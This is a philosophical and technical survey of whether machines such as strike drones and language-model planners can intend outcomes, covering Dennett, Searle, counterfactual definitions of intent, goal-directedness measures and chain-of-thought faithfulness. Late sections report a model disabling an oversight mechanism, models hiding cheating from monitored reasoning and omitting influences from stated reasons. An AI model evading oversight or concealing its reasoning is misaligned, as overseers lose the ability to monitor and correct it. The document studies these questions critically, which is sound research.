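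Dennett considers the objection that if a thermostat has beliefs, it is hard to see what doesn't. Even the lectern he is speaking from could be described as wanting above all to stay where it is. He replies that this description predicts nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put, whereas describing a thermostat in this way does predict what it will do. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett also requires the description to unify behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases, so "it wants food" unifies them when physiology cannot. A thermostat does not meet this standard, because one switch accounts for everything it does. A drone that can follow a truck, wait for it or cut it off, as the situation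 requires, has a much better claim to having intentions by this standard than one that fires at anything warm.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to show that such patterns are not just imposed by the observer. He prints several grids of 900 black and white dots, each showing a row of black bars with some amount of random noise. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. The same test applies to a flight log. A drone that adjusts its controls ten times a second for two hours produces 72,000 entries. If "it follows the ammunition truck and keeps out of sight", plus a list of exceptions, reproduces those entries in less space,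 the pattern is real. This is a good argument that the pattern is real but a weaker one that it is mental, because "it steers towards the hottest point" would compress a missile's log just as well.

Dennett also replies that believers differ by degree, which he illustrates by imagining improvements to the thermostat. As built, it has no concept of heat. Its states amount only to "the A is too F", because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could then give it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and so leaves fewer things that its states could be about. The road drone is still fairly easy to move to another job. If engineers gave it a different classifier and a tank of weedkiller,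 the part of its software that now outputs "ammunition truck, strike" could make it spray thistles. By Dennett's standard, then, the drone believes something about the vehicle but very little about ammunition.

It can also be unclear whose intention it is. Suppose the link had held and a pilot had flown the drone by hand. The enemy driver would have predicted the drone's behavior just as successfully by treating it as wanting the truck, although it was the pilot who wanted it. Dennett could reply that the intentional stance then applies to the drone and pilot together. But then the driver can infer from his successful predictions only that there is an intention, and he has to look inside the system to find out whose it is.

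### Where the meaning comes from

Searle thought that an ordinary computer could not have intentions of its own, and he defended the same view of programs with his Chinese room argument. He distinguished original, or intrinsic, intentionality from derived intentionality. A driver's belief that there is a truck ahead has original intentionality because it is about the truck however anyone else interprets it, while a map's intentionality is derived from the people who use it to represent the road. In his view, the intentionality of the drone's label is also derived. The label means "ammunition truck" because engineers wrote it and officers read it, and without people to interpret it, it would be just a pattern of voltages.

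If Searle is right, the drone has no intentions of its own, and neither would a far more capable one. Dennett answered that people are in the same position, since natural selection built human brains for its own "purposes", much as engineers build drones, and human thoughts are still about things. Searle's side can reply that natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no thoughts, so human thoughts can't borrow their meaning from it.

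Functionalists reject the distinction. They hold that a state is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role, so there is no further question about whether its meaning is borrowed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys several such theories and concludes that most of them allow that language-model agents have beliefs and desires. The exception it discusses is psychofunctionalism, which requires a state to play the role that scientific psychology finds in humans. A machine with a very different internal organisation might not meet this requirement, however well it behaved. Functionalists' answers therefore depend on how closely they think a machine's workings must match ours.

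### What learning adds

Other philosophers agree that meaning needs a source but find it in history. Fred Dretske thought that learning could supply it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with red pellets, and partly because of this correlation, the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. The state then represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action that the representation governs. Others, such as Ruth Millikan, appeal to biological function, so evolution can also give a state its meaning. In both accounts, history sets a standard that the state can fail to meet. This explains how the drone's label could be wrong, rather than just being a state that tanker-shaped things trigger.

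Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from design. Without that requirement a thermostat would qualify, but wanting to exclude thermostats is hardly an argument for the requirement, even if it is perhaps the motive. The theory also has a problem with weapons trained in simulators. If a drone's "truck" state correlated with images of trucks during training, a defender of the theory has to explain why that state is now about real trucks.

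Butlin accepts the learning requirement but argues that it is not sufficient. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. Butlin attributes this to how it was trained. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system receives the right answer for each picture and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), the system receives only a score, and its actions change what it faces next. It therefore has to learn that some actions are worth taking because of their consequences.

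One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step the program moves that estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. Suppose firing at a distant truck has an estimated value of 4, because the shot often misses. Waiting behind a barn earns no immediate reward and starts with an estimate of 0, but it leads to a position from which firing is worth 10. With *γ* at 0.9, the error for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the program raises its estimate. After enough practice runs the estimate approaches 9, and the drone waits. Butlin claims that systems trained in this way are agents in a minimal sense, because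 they act as they do for the sake of later results. If he is right, a typical trained drone is an agent because the policy that flies it has goals, even though the classifier that mislabelled the truck has none.

It is less clear that the goals are the drone's own, because its designers chose what would count as a reward. A trainer who rewards a dog with biscuits relies on a liking the dog already has.

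In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that searching ahead is only a sophisticated form of pursuing a goal. He proposes that acting for reasons takes beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether something simpler might also be enough.

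Dung treats this ability, which he calls intentionality, as one of five dimensions of agency. The others are goal-directedness, autonomy (starting to act without a prompt and learning from experience), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help) and planning. The road drone would score unevenly on these, because it pursues a goal and flies itself but cannot reflect on whether stopping this truck is a good reason to fire. Dung rates a machine's efficacy as low while a human supervises and corrects it, and as high once it acts on the physical world without monitoring. The drone's efficacy therefore rises when its link fails mid-flight, though its software stays the same. This seems right about agency, and it is a reason not to treat agency and intention as the same thing.

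### Do language models have intentions?

Most of the recent dispute is about language models, and much of it concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a test close to Dennett's. They infer a hidden belief from what a model does and test how well that belief predicts the model's outputs. They find that belief is a useful concept for describing highly capable models, and that such predictions generally improve as models become more capable.

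Goals are harder to establish. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares a language model with a dog near unattended food. We are fairly sure what a dog wants, so its behaviour shows us what it believes. Nobody is sure what, if anything, a language model wants. In conversation, a model's only acts are its statements, so if it contradicts itself, there is no separate behaviour to show which statement it believes. This is less of a problem with a military planning system that can issue commands. If it writes "hold fire" and then orders a strike, the order is evidence that it did not intend to hold fire.

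On the other side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument, based on Millikan's theory, that language models' words really are about things. The overview replies that even if this is true, it does not follow that the models have mental states. The reply is sound, but it does not address Smolin and Wilder's claim, which is about useful description. The two sides partly disagree about what should count as having a belief.

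Neither position settles whether a model has intentions in Bratman's sense, which requires a lasting commitment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies Bratman to AI agents, warns that a system does not become more of an agent just because it can do more. Even if a language-model planner's written plan guides its actions, deleting the text may also delete the commitment. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks inside the model instead. Its method is to read out a sub-goal, change it, and have a second model judge whether the text that follows fits the new one. A positive result would be evidence of a goal in the functional sense, though a goal that disappeared with the next prompt would still not be an intention.

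### A missile, a drone and a planner

Comparing three weapons shows where the accounts differ. The first is a simple heat-seeking missile, which steers towards the hottest point in view after a pilot chooses the target. The second is the road drone with hand-written BDI plans. The third is a language model that receives the commander's order as text, writes a plan and sends instructions to aircraft.

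| Account | Guided missile | Loitering drone | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | No. It has no answer to "why?" | In structure only. The entry that steers it also gives the answer, but it may know nothing | Doubtful. It answers fluently, but may be guessing about itself |
| Davidson | No. It has no belief separate from a desire | Yes, if functional states count as beliefs and desires | Yes, on the same condition, if the reason it gives caused the action |
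| Bratman | No. It has nothing to settle or reconsider | Yes. Its plan persists and rules out others | Only while the written plan constrains its later steps |
| Intentional stance | Barely. "Steers towards heat" predicts as much | Yes, to a modest degree | Yes, and about many more subjects |
| Searle | No | No. Engineers and officers supply the meaning | No, for the same reason |
| Learning history | No. It has learned nothing | No, because people wrote its plans | Perhaps, if its training rewarded whole sequences of actions |

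If its makers had trained the drone by reward, it would have a learning history and, on Butlin's view, goals, but it might no longer store any plan that resists reconsideration. The drone with hand-written code has the clearest commitments of any machine in the table, and a programmer put each of them in the library.

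## Can a machine's intent be defined and measured?

An investigator who accepts that the road drone has goals in the functional sense still has to find out which results of the strike it was aiming for. The explosion destroyed a truck, killed a bystander, used up a munition and presumably woke people miles away. Several computer scientists have proposed calculating which of these results the drone intended by asking what it would have done if a given result had been certain to happen anyway.

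### Would it still have fired?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the rough idea that an agent intends a result of its action if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a test, in which an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

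Suppose the drone can strike or hold, and its missile never misses. Its designers give it 10 points for a destroyed truck and deduct 1 for each missile fired. Striking scores 9 and holding scores 0, so the drone strikes. Now suppose that something else will destroy the truck if the drone holds. Holding then scores 10, because the truck is destroyed without the drone firing a missile. The drone would now hold, so it intended to destroy the truck when it struck. Suppose instead that the bystander will die whatever the drone does. Striking still scores 9 and holding 0, so the drone would still strike, which means it did not intend her death.

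If the drone instead earned 12 points for each person removed and nothing for trucks, striking would score 11. If her death were guaranteed, holding fire would score 12, so the drone would hold. This drone therefore did intend to kill her, although video of the strike would look the same under either scoring.

In symbols, let *EU*(*a*) be the expected utility of action *a*, which is the agent's average score given the probabilities it assigns. Let *o*ₐ be the values that the outcomes *O* take when the agent does *a*. The basic test is whether

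*EU*(*a*) ≤ max *EU*(*a′*; *O* = *o*ₐ)

where *a′* ranges over a chosen set of alternative actions. For the drone that earns points for trucks, 9 ≤ 10 is true of the truck and 9 ≤ 0 is false of the bystander.

This test fails when an agent has two reasons to act. If the drone earns 10 for the truck and 12 for the person, striking scores 21. Holding fire scores only 10 if the truck's destruction is guaranteed and only 12 if the person's death is, so the test implies that the drone intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with a man who bombs a lunch table because he wants both diners dead. They solve it by testing sets of outcomes. If both outcomes are guaranteed, holding fire scores 22, which beats 21. The agent intends to affect every outcome in a set that passes, provided that no smaller set inside it also passes. This condition excludes side effects. If the drone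 earns points only for trucks, the truck and the death pass as a pair, but the truck also passes alone, so the death does not count as intended.

| What earns points | Strike | Hold, truck destroyed anyway | Hold, bystander dead anyway | Hold, both anyway | What the drone intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a truck | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 | The truck's destruction |
| 12 for a person | 11 | 0 | 12 | 12 | The death |
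| Both | 21 | 10 | 12 | 22 | Both |

An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result that occurs. A surgeon operates to affect whether a patient lives, but does not intend death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require that the intended result be the best for the agent among those it thought possible.

Ward and colleagues show that this addition causes trouble when the best result is outside the agent's control. They imagine an algorithm that picks videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the viewer falls asleep with the app running, which is ideal for the algorithm although it cannot make this happen. On the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the viewer to "watch" only on the nights when she is asleep. Ward and colleagues fix this by tying each intention to particular circumstances. They compare the agent's policy *π* with an alternative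 *π′*, and ask whether

*EU*(*π*) ≤ *EU*(*π′*; *Y* = *Y*(*π*) in circumstances *W*)

Here *Y* is a set of outcomes, *Y*(*π*) is how they turn out under *π*, and *W* specifies, for each outcome, the circumstances in which we hold it fixed. Neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything unnecessary. Ward and colleagues prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. If, in the drone's model, a mine will destroy the truck whatever the drone does, the drone cannot intend the truck's destruction.

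The calculation uses the drone's own model, so the drone's mistake of fact about the truck, which was actually carrying water, does not change the result.

### Choices that change the answer

The arithmetic is exact, but someone has to choose its inputs, starting with the alternatives to the drone's action. Suppose the drone carries a missile and a larger bomb, and using either subtracts 1 point. Either would destroy the truck, worth 10 points, and the bomb would also destroy a barn, worth 3. The drone drops the bomb and scores 12. Compared with holding fire, it intended to destroy both, because holding fire would score at least 12 only if both were certain to be destroyed anyway. Compared with firing the missile, it intended to destroy only the barn, because the missile would also score 12 if the barn were certain to be destroyed.

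Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the same point with the example of a man choosing between two jobs, and accept that people may disagree about the right comparison. They suggest comparing an action with the default, which is often doing nothing, and sometimes with what society regards as the moral choice. After a real strike, the comparison with the missile might be more informative, because people would already know why the drone attacked the truck but not why it used the bomb.

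Whether a machine counts as intending an outcome also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Suppose a drone stops a truck by shooting its driver. A modeller could draw one arrow from the bullet hitting the driver to his death, and another from the hit to the truck stopping. On this model the drone intended to hit him but not to kill him, since the truck would have stopped even if he had lived. If the modeller treats the hit and the death as a single event, the drone intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach this result with a version of the trolley problem in which one man's body stops a runaway trolley before it reaches five others. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent", and think the single event is the right model for someone who cannot imagine the hit without the death. A manufacturer under investigation would have an incentive to model the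 hit and the death as separate events, so that the drone would not count as intending to kill.

A machine's model may also have no variable for bystanders. If the drone's model contains only a vehicle, a missile and a score, nobody can work out what the drone would have done had the woman's death been guaranteed. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal diagram contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its score. The drone's diagram has no such path through the woman's death, so the drone did not intend it. The drone did not foresee her death either, which rules out oblique intent.

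This seems right about the drone, but it means that developers could guarantee the same verdict for every strike by writing software that doesn't account for people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of blameworthiness avoids this problem by letting us replace the agent's actual probabilities with the ones it should have had, as we would for a doctor who harms a patient because he was too lazy to read a drug's warnings. For the drone, we would consider what its developers should have made the software predict instead of what it did predict.

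A drone can intend an outcome that amounts to killing a person even if nothing in its software is labelled "person". Suppose its designers give it points whenever a warm shape on its camera goes cold. It would not fire its missile if the shape were about to go cold anyway. When it does fire, it intends to make the shape go cold, which for a person on a road amounts to death.

### Testing the machine from outside

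So far we have assumed that an investigator can read the drone's beliefs and scores. A reward-trained policy doesn't store these in readable form, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Run the machine in a situation, then run it again with some outcome already fixed, and see whether it does something else. If Γ(*M*) is what the machine does in situation *M*, the test is whether

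Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed)

where *Y* again contains nothing unnecessary. A tester could place a burning truck at the bend in a simulator. If the drone now saves its missile, that is evidence that it had been trying to destroy the truck.

Ward and colleagues apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it in front of the trained program, the program ignored it and ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Programs trained with coins in many places did change course. A drone that has only encountered ammunition trucks heading north might similarly have learned to attack northbound traffic, and nobody would notice until an ammunition truck came south.

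They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When told that its goal was to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". By the behavioural test, it intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple".

Another of their cases shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Because the model's behaviour changed once the user claimed to have the knowledge already, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach someone to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than the outcome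 it was supposed to fix. The burning truck case has the same weakness, since the drone might hold its fire because smoke is blocking its camera.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and internal definitions agree if the machine maximises its score under every change and switches from its original policy whenever the alternative scores at least as well. No real weapon is likely to meet those conditions exactly. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 came close enough for the test to be useful, but concede that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumptions. They also say that checking every relevant combination of outcomes is infeasible.

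### Agents, goals and foreseen harm

Before asking what a system intends, we might ask whether it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if relevant features of their environment changed. A landmine is not an agent by this definition, because it would explode in the same way whatever effect the explosion had.

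Kenton's method gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead, based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They build a set of imaginary agents that pursue a given goal with different levels of skill and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better than chance the best of these predicts the real system:

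goal-directedness = max E[log *p*(action) − log(1/*n*)]

where *p* is the probability that an imaginary agent gives to the action taken, *n* is the number of available actions, E is an average over the system's behaviour, and the sum covers each decision if there are several. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. One that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that picks at random scores 0. The same numbers would apply to a drone that chooses between striking and holding, if half the trucks it meets carry ammunition and the goal is to hit only those.

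A drone that always spared the ammunition and hit the water would also score 0.69 on this measure, since the goal predicts its behaviour just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest marking such cases with a minus sign. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions and options, so a drone's score is not comparable with a simpler weapon's. The measure also cannot distinguish between goals that always go together. If every truck on the road had a person beside it, "destroys trucks" and "kills people" would predict the drone's behaviour equally well.

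*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". The number does depend on the causal model and list of possible goals that the tester supplies. But two testers who agree on those will get the same number, whereas they might form different impressions from the same video.

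A goal-directedness score doesn't address harm that a machine foresees but doesn't seek. Ashton proposes definitions of intent for legal use that are meant to assume as little as possible about how an AI system works. In Ward and colleagues' summary of these definitions, an agent must foresee a result to intend it, but need not think it likely or succeed in producing it. An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. It can also obliquely intend side effects, as when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die.

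Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the bomber did not intend those deaths, because the definition covers only direct intent. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent without requiring knowledge of the agent's utility function. If a drone forecast the bystander's death, an investigator would need to find the forecast but not the utility function, which is an advantage because the forecast might appear in a log. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that law has never treated intent as a simple report on someone's inner states.

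Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026) start from neuroscience instead. They propose measuring five features of intentional action in people or machines: conflict level, cognitive control, memory, endogeny (roughly, how much an action originates within the agent) and pattern complexity. They describe this as a blueprint for a definition.

| Method | What it gives | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
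| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and Ward and colleagues' internal version | The outcomes that the agent intended | The agent's causal model, probabilities and scores, and a set of alternatives |
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural version | The same, if the machine adapts well | Repeated runs with outcomes fixed, and a causal model that matches the machine's |
| *Discovering Agents* | Whether the system is an agent | How it adapts to changes, and hand-made labels for which variables are mechanisms |
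| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts the system | A causal model, records of behaviour, and one or more possible goals |
| *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* | Whether a side effect counts as obliquely intended | What the agent foresaw, but not its scores |
| Pandžić and colleagues | Five features of intentional action | Records relating the agent to its environment and its past actions |

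### The intention gap

A tester can rerun a drone in a simulator, but a commander in a war may see a recommendation once and have little time to approve it. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review in April, the cognitive neuroscientist Maoz (2026) argues that such approval protects people less than it seems to. Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system computes and what its human overseer can understand before the weapon fires. An overseer who doesn't know what the system is pursuing is "effectively flying blind". Maoz wants much more research into how these systems work internally, including research that borrows from the study of human intention.

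One reply is that overseers should measure what a system does and disregard its intentions. The water truck was destroyed because of a classification error, and engineers can count such errors. They could test the software on thousands of tankers at dusk, publish how often it misclassifies them as ammunition trucks, and compare that rate with human analysts' error rate. A naval officer who launches a cruise missile does not need to understand its guidance algorithm, only its performance and the ways it can fail. On this view, looking inside a network is useful for the same reason debugging is, and does not require assuming that the network has a mind.

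The reply is convincing about the water truck but less so about a machine with the wrong goal, because an error rate describes only the conditions tested. A drone that earns points for trucks and one that earns points for people would have identical records on any road where trucks and people always appear together. Knowing which drone it was would help a commander predict what it would do in a crowded market. But finding out would mean separating the trucks from the people and watching what the drone did, which is a measurement of behaviour. The two sides could therefore agree on the experiments, though the reply's proponents would not call the result an intention.

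### Can the machine just explain itself?

A language-model planner can write out its reasoning before it answers, which seems to offer an easier way to close the gap. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An officer who reads "the convoy is carrying ammunition, so strike at the bend" will naturally take this as the planner's motive, but it is a motive only if the text is faithful.

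A model's stated reasoning often isn't what drives its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. These changes swayed the models' answers without any corresponding change in their stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it out, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. An officer could run a similar test on a military planning system that gives the presence of ammunition as its reason for a strike, by changing "ammunition" to "water" in its reasoning. If the system still ordered the strike, the stated reason probably was not driving the decision. Lanham and colleagues' results varied between models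 and tasks.

Models trained by reward to reason at length are more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue in the prompt and looked at cases where it had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for the ordinary DeepSeek model. An overseer relying on R1's explanations would still have missed the real influence in about two cases out of five, and the test covered only one kind of influence, on general-knowledge questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that a model can give the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A planning model might, for example, answer yes when asked whether truck A is likelier than truck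 B to carry ammunition, and yes again when asked the reverse.

A model's stated reasoning can be accurate and still leave out what matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how far an overseer can rely on the text to monitor the model. A planner could give its true reasons for thinking that a truck carries ammunition without mentioning that it had ignored everyone standing nearby. Earlier research reviewed in *Lie to Me* found that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to targeting.

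A better check is to treat the stated reason as a prediction. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes changing the factor in the prompt that a model called decisive, then checking whether the answer changes as the model's reasoning implied. If the planner writes that it would hold fire with a civilian present, testers can add a civilian to the prompt and see whether it does. This is close to the behavioural test of intent, except that testers choose what to vary from the model's stated reason. *Position* adds that developers could train models to pass such checks.

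Examining a network's internal states might help when its text is inadequate evidence of intent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour by changing its surroundings and giving it several goals at once, and also probes its internal states. On the AITEC podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses whether any such states work like intentions, by directing action, supporting plans and holding the system to a commitment. He finds that current models resemble agents with intentions in some respects but not in others.

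*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that probing for goals means searching for objectives that nobody has specified. A researcher who finds a pattern that correlates with "truck" still has to show that the model uses it, and uses it as a target rather than as a description of the road. Altering the pattern and watching what the model does would be much better evidence than finding the pattern.

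### One incident is not a motive

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed a motive to AI agents in its investigation of an incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, explains why such attributions need careful support. It reviews research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

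Those attempts produced wonderful stories. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan for the first time and signed "water bird". But her trainers raised her like a child, and researchers tended to record the most impressive signs without checking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, recorded all its sessions and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Its longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. A simpler explanation than language was that the chimpanzee had learned to keep signing until food arrived.

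Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming, such as relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions and describing models in mental terms without justification. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. They then gave it information showing that its developers wanted something else, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This is evidence that the model was able to disable oversight, but testing whether it tends to do so unprompted requires a comparison with runs that lack the forceful instruction.

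Summerfield and colleagues are also wary of treating a model's stated reasoning as a reliable account of why it acted. In one set of experiments, when a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Some researchers took this as a sign of deception, but a model might leave out a hint because its text doesn't record everything that affects its answers. Monitoring the text more closely may not solve the problem, since there is some evidence that models monitored for cheating learn to keep any mention of it out of their reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better experiments because they think the risk of scheming is serious.

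The same standards would apply to a military investigation. Suppose the planner's log contains the line "remove the witness" shortly before the strike that killed the bystander. The investigators would need to know how often the planner writes such lines when no strike follows, and how often it orders the same strike without writing them. They could rerun the two hours many times, with the truck already burning in some runs and the bystander absent in others. If the planner ordered the strike just as often without her there, the line in the log would be poor evidence that it intended to kill her.

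## Does a machine understand its orders and its targets?

Rerunning a strike in a simulator can show which results a machine was pursuing, but a machine might pursue a result without understanding it. A soldier doing the drone's job would need to recognise objects, such as a truck with a tank on the back, and understand the purpose of her order. If her commander wanted ammunition trucks stopped because the guns they supplied were shelling a town, a soldier who knew this would not fire at a truck after the gun crews had surrendered. She would also need to judge what people were doing and why, since a man running towards the truck might be fetching a rifle from the cab or rescuing a child.

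The drone performed only object recognition, and it did so incorrectly. Its chain of goals ended at "stop ammunition" and did not include the reason for that goal.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who reads no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside push slips of Chinese writing under the door. The man looks up the characters by their shapes and copies out the reply listed in the rulebook. The rules are so good that the people outside believe a Chinese speaker is answering them, but the man still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. If the slips were reconnaissance reports and the replies were strike orders, the man could direct air strikes without knowing that the messages were about a war.

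Supporters of the "systems reply" say that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one component, like a processor, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply think that a man who had memorised millions of rules might have a second set of abilities that he could not consult, and that his own ignorance of Chinese would not settle whether those abilities amounted to understanding.

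The "robot reply" fits the drone better. Its supporters say that the program in the room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world, and that a program with a camera and limbs could connect its symbols to things. Searle answered that a camera would only send the man more symbols, and pointed out that supporters of the reply give up the original claim that running the right program is enough. If the reply is right, the road drone, which connects "truck" with trucks through a camera, might oddly come closer to understanding the word than a language model trained only on text about logistics.

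If Searle is right, no test could show that a machine understands, because the man in the room would pass it too. That makes his argument hard to use when choosing between two drones. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle offered a more practical starting point by tying understanding to what someone can do. On this view, a lieutenant understands an order if she can explain it, say what follows from it, notice when it no longer makes sense, and carry it out in circumstances it did not mention. Abilities come in degrees and are often patchy, so a machine might understand roads fairly well but not understand surrender at all. A sceptic can object that testing abilities measures only the outward signs of understanding. A machine might also pass by having memorised the answers, so the tests must include new cases.

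### Civilians, surrender and hostile intent

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether someone may be attacked therefore depends on their role and current actions, and appearance is only evidence of these. A classifier might output "person with rifle, 94 per cent", which does not show whether the person belongs to an armed group, is guarding sheep, or gave up fighting last year. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes giving reconnaissance software a catalogue of what its sensors might observe, with entries for military, civilian, wounded and adolescent people, and for buildings such as schools and hospitals. The software could then record that a man was a civilian, but it would still have to infer this from the images.

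Surrender depends on an expressed intention. A man with raised arms might be surrendering, shading his eyes or directing a mortar crew, and telling these apart requires knowing what he did a moment earlier and watching what he does next. *IntentVLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing human intentions from video, notes that conventional methods choose from a fixed list of labels. If the list contained only "attacking", "fleeing" and "waiting", the software would mislabel every surrender as one of those. *IntentVLM* instead has a model propose possible goals before choosing among them, so "surrendering" is at least a possible answer.

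To judge hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, an observer needs to know what the other side can do and what has happened so far, as well as how it is moving. In *AeroIntent*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can identify a drone's mission from radar and camera images. They simulated 990 flights using 22 flight programs, each labelled as transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike or escape. Their system was right 71.56 per cent of the time on flight programs not used in its training, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

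Every flight program ran with each of five payloads: nothing, a box, a bomb, a gun and a missile. The labels describe kinds of flight path, so an unarmed drone that flew straight at the target counted as a "strike", while a drone that carried a missile past it counted as "transit". Flight paths are useful evidence of intent, but a courier delivering a parcel to the roof might fly much as an attacker would.

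*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports a higher accuracy, 93 per cent, but uses a rule to label an aircraft "hostile" if it belongs to a threatening type and its behaviour counts as attacking. The score measures how often the software's output matches the rule's. If the rule labelled a lost or defecting pilot hostile, the same label from the software would count as correct.

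### Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

The law also prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage anticipated. For the strike on the road, someone would have to estimate who was within range of the blast, whether the drone could wait until the truck had passed the woman, and how much one load of ammunition would matter that afternoon. The label "ammunition truck" is not enough to make any of these estimates. A better camera might help the machine count the bystanders, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which no camera can show. A machine that does not know what its order is for therefore cannot weigh the expected harm against the advantage.

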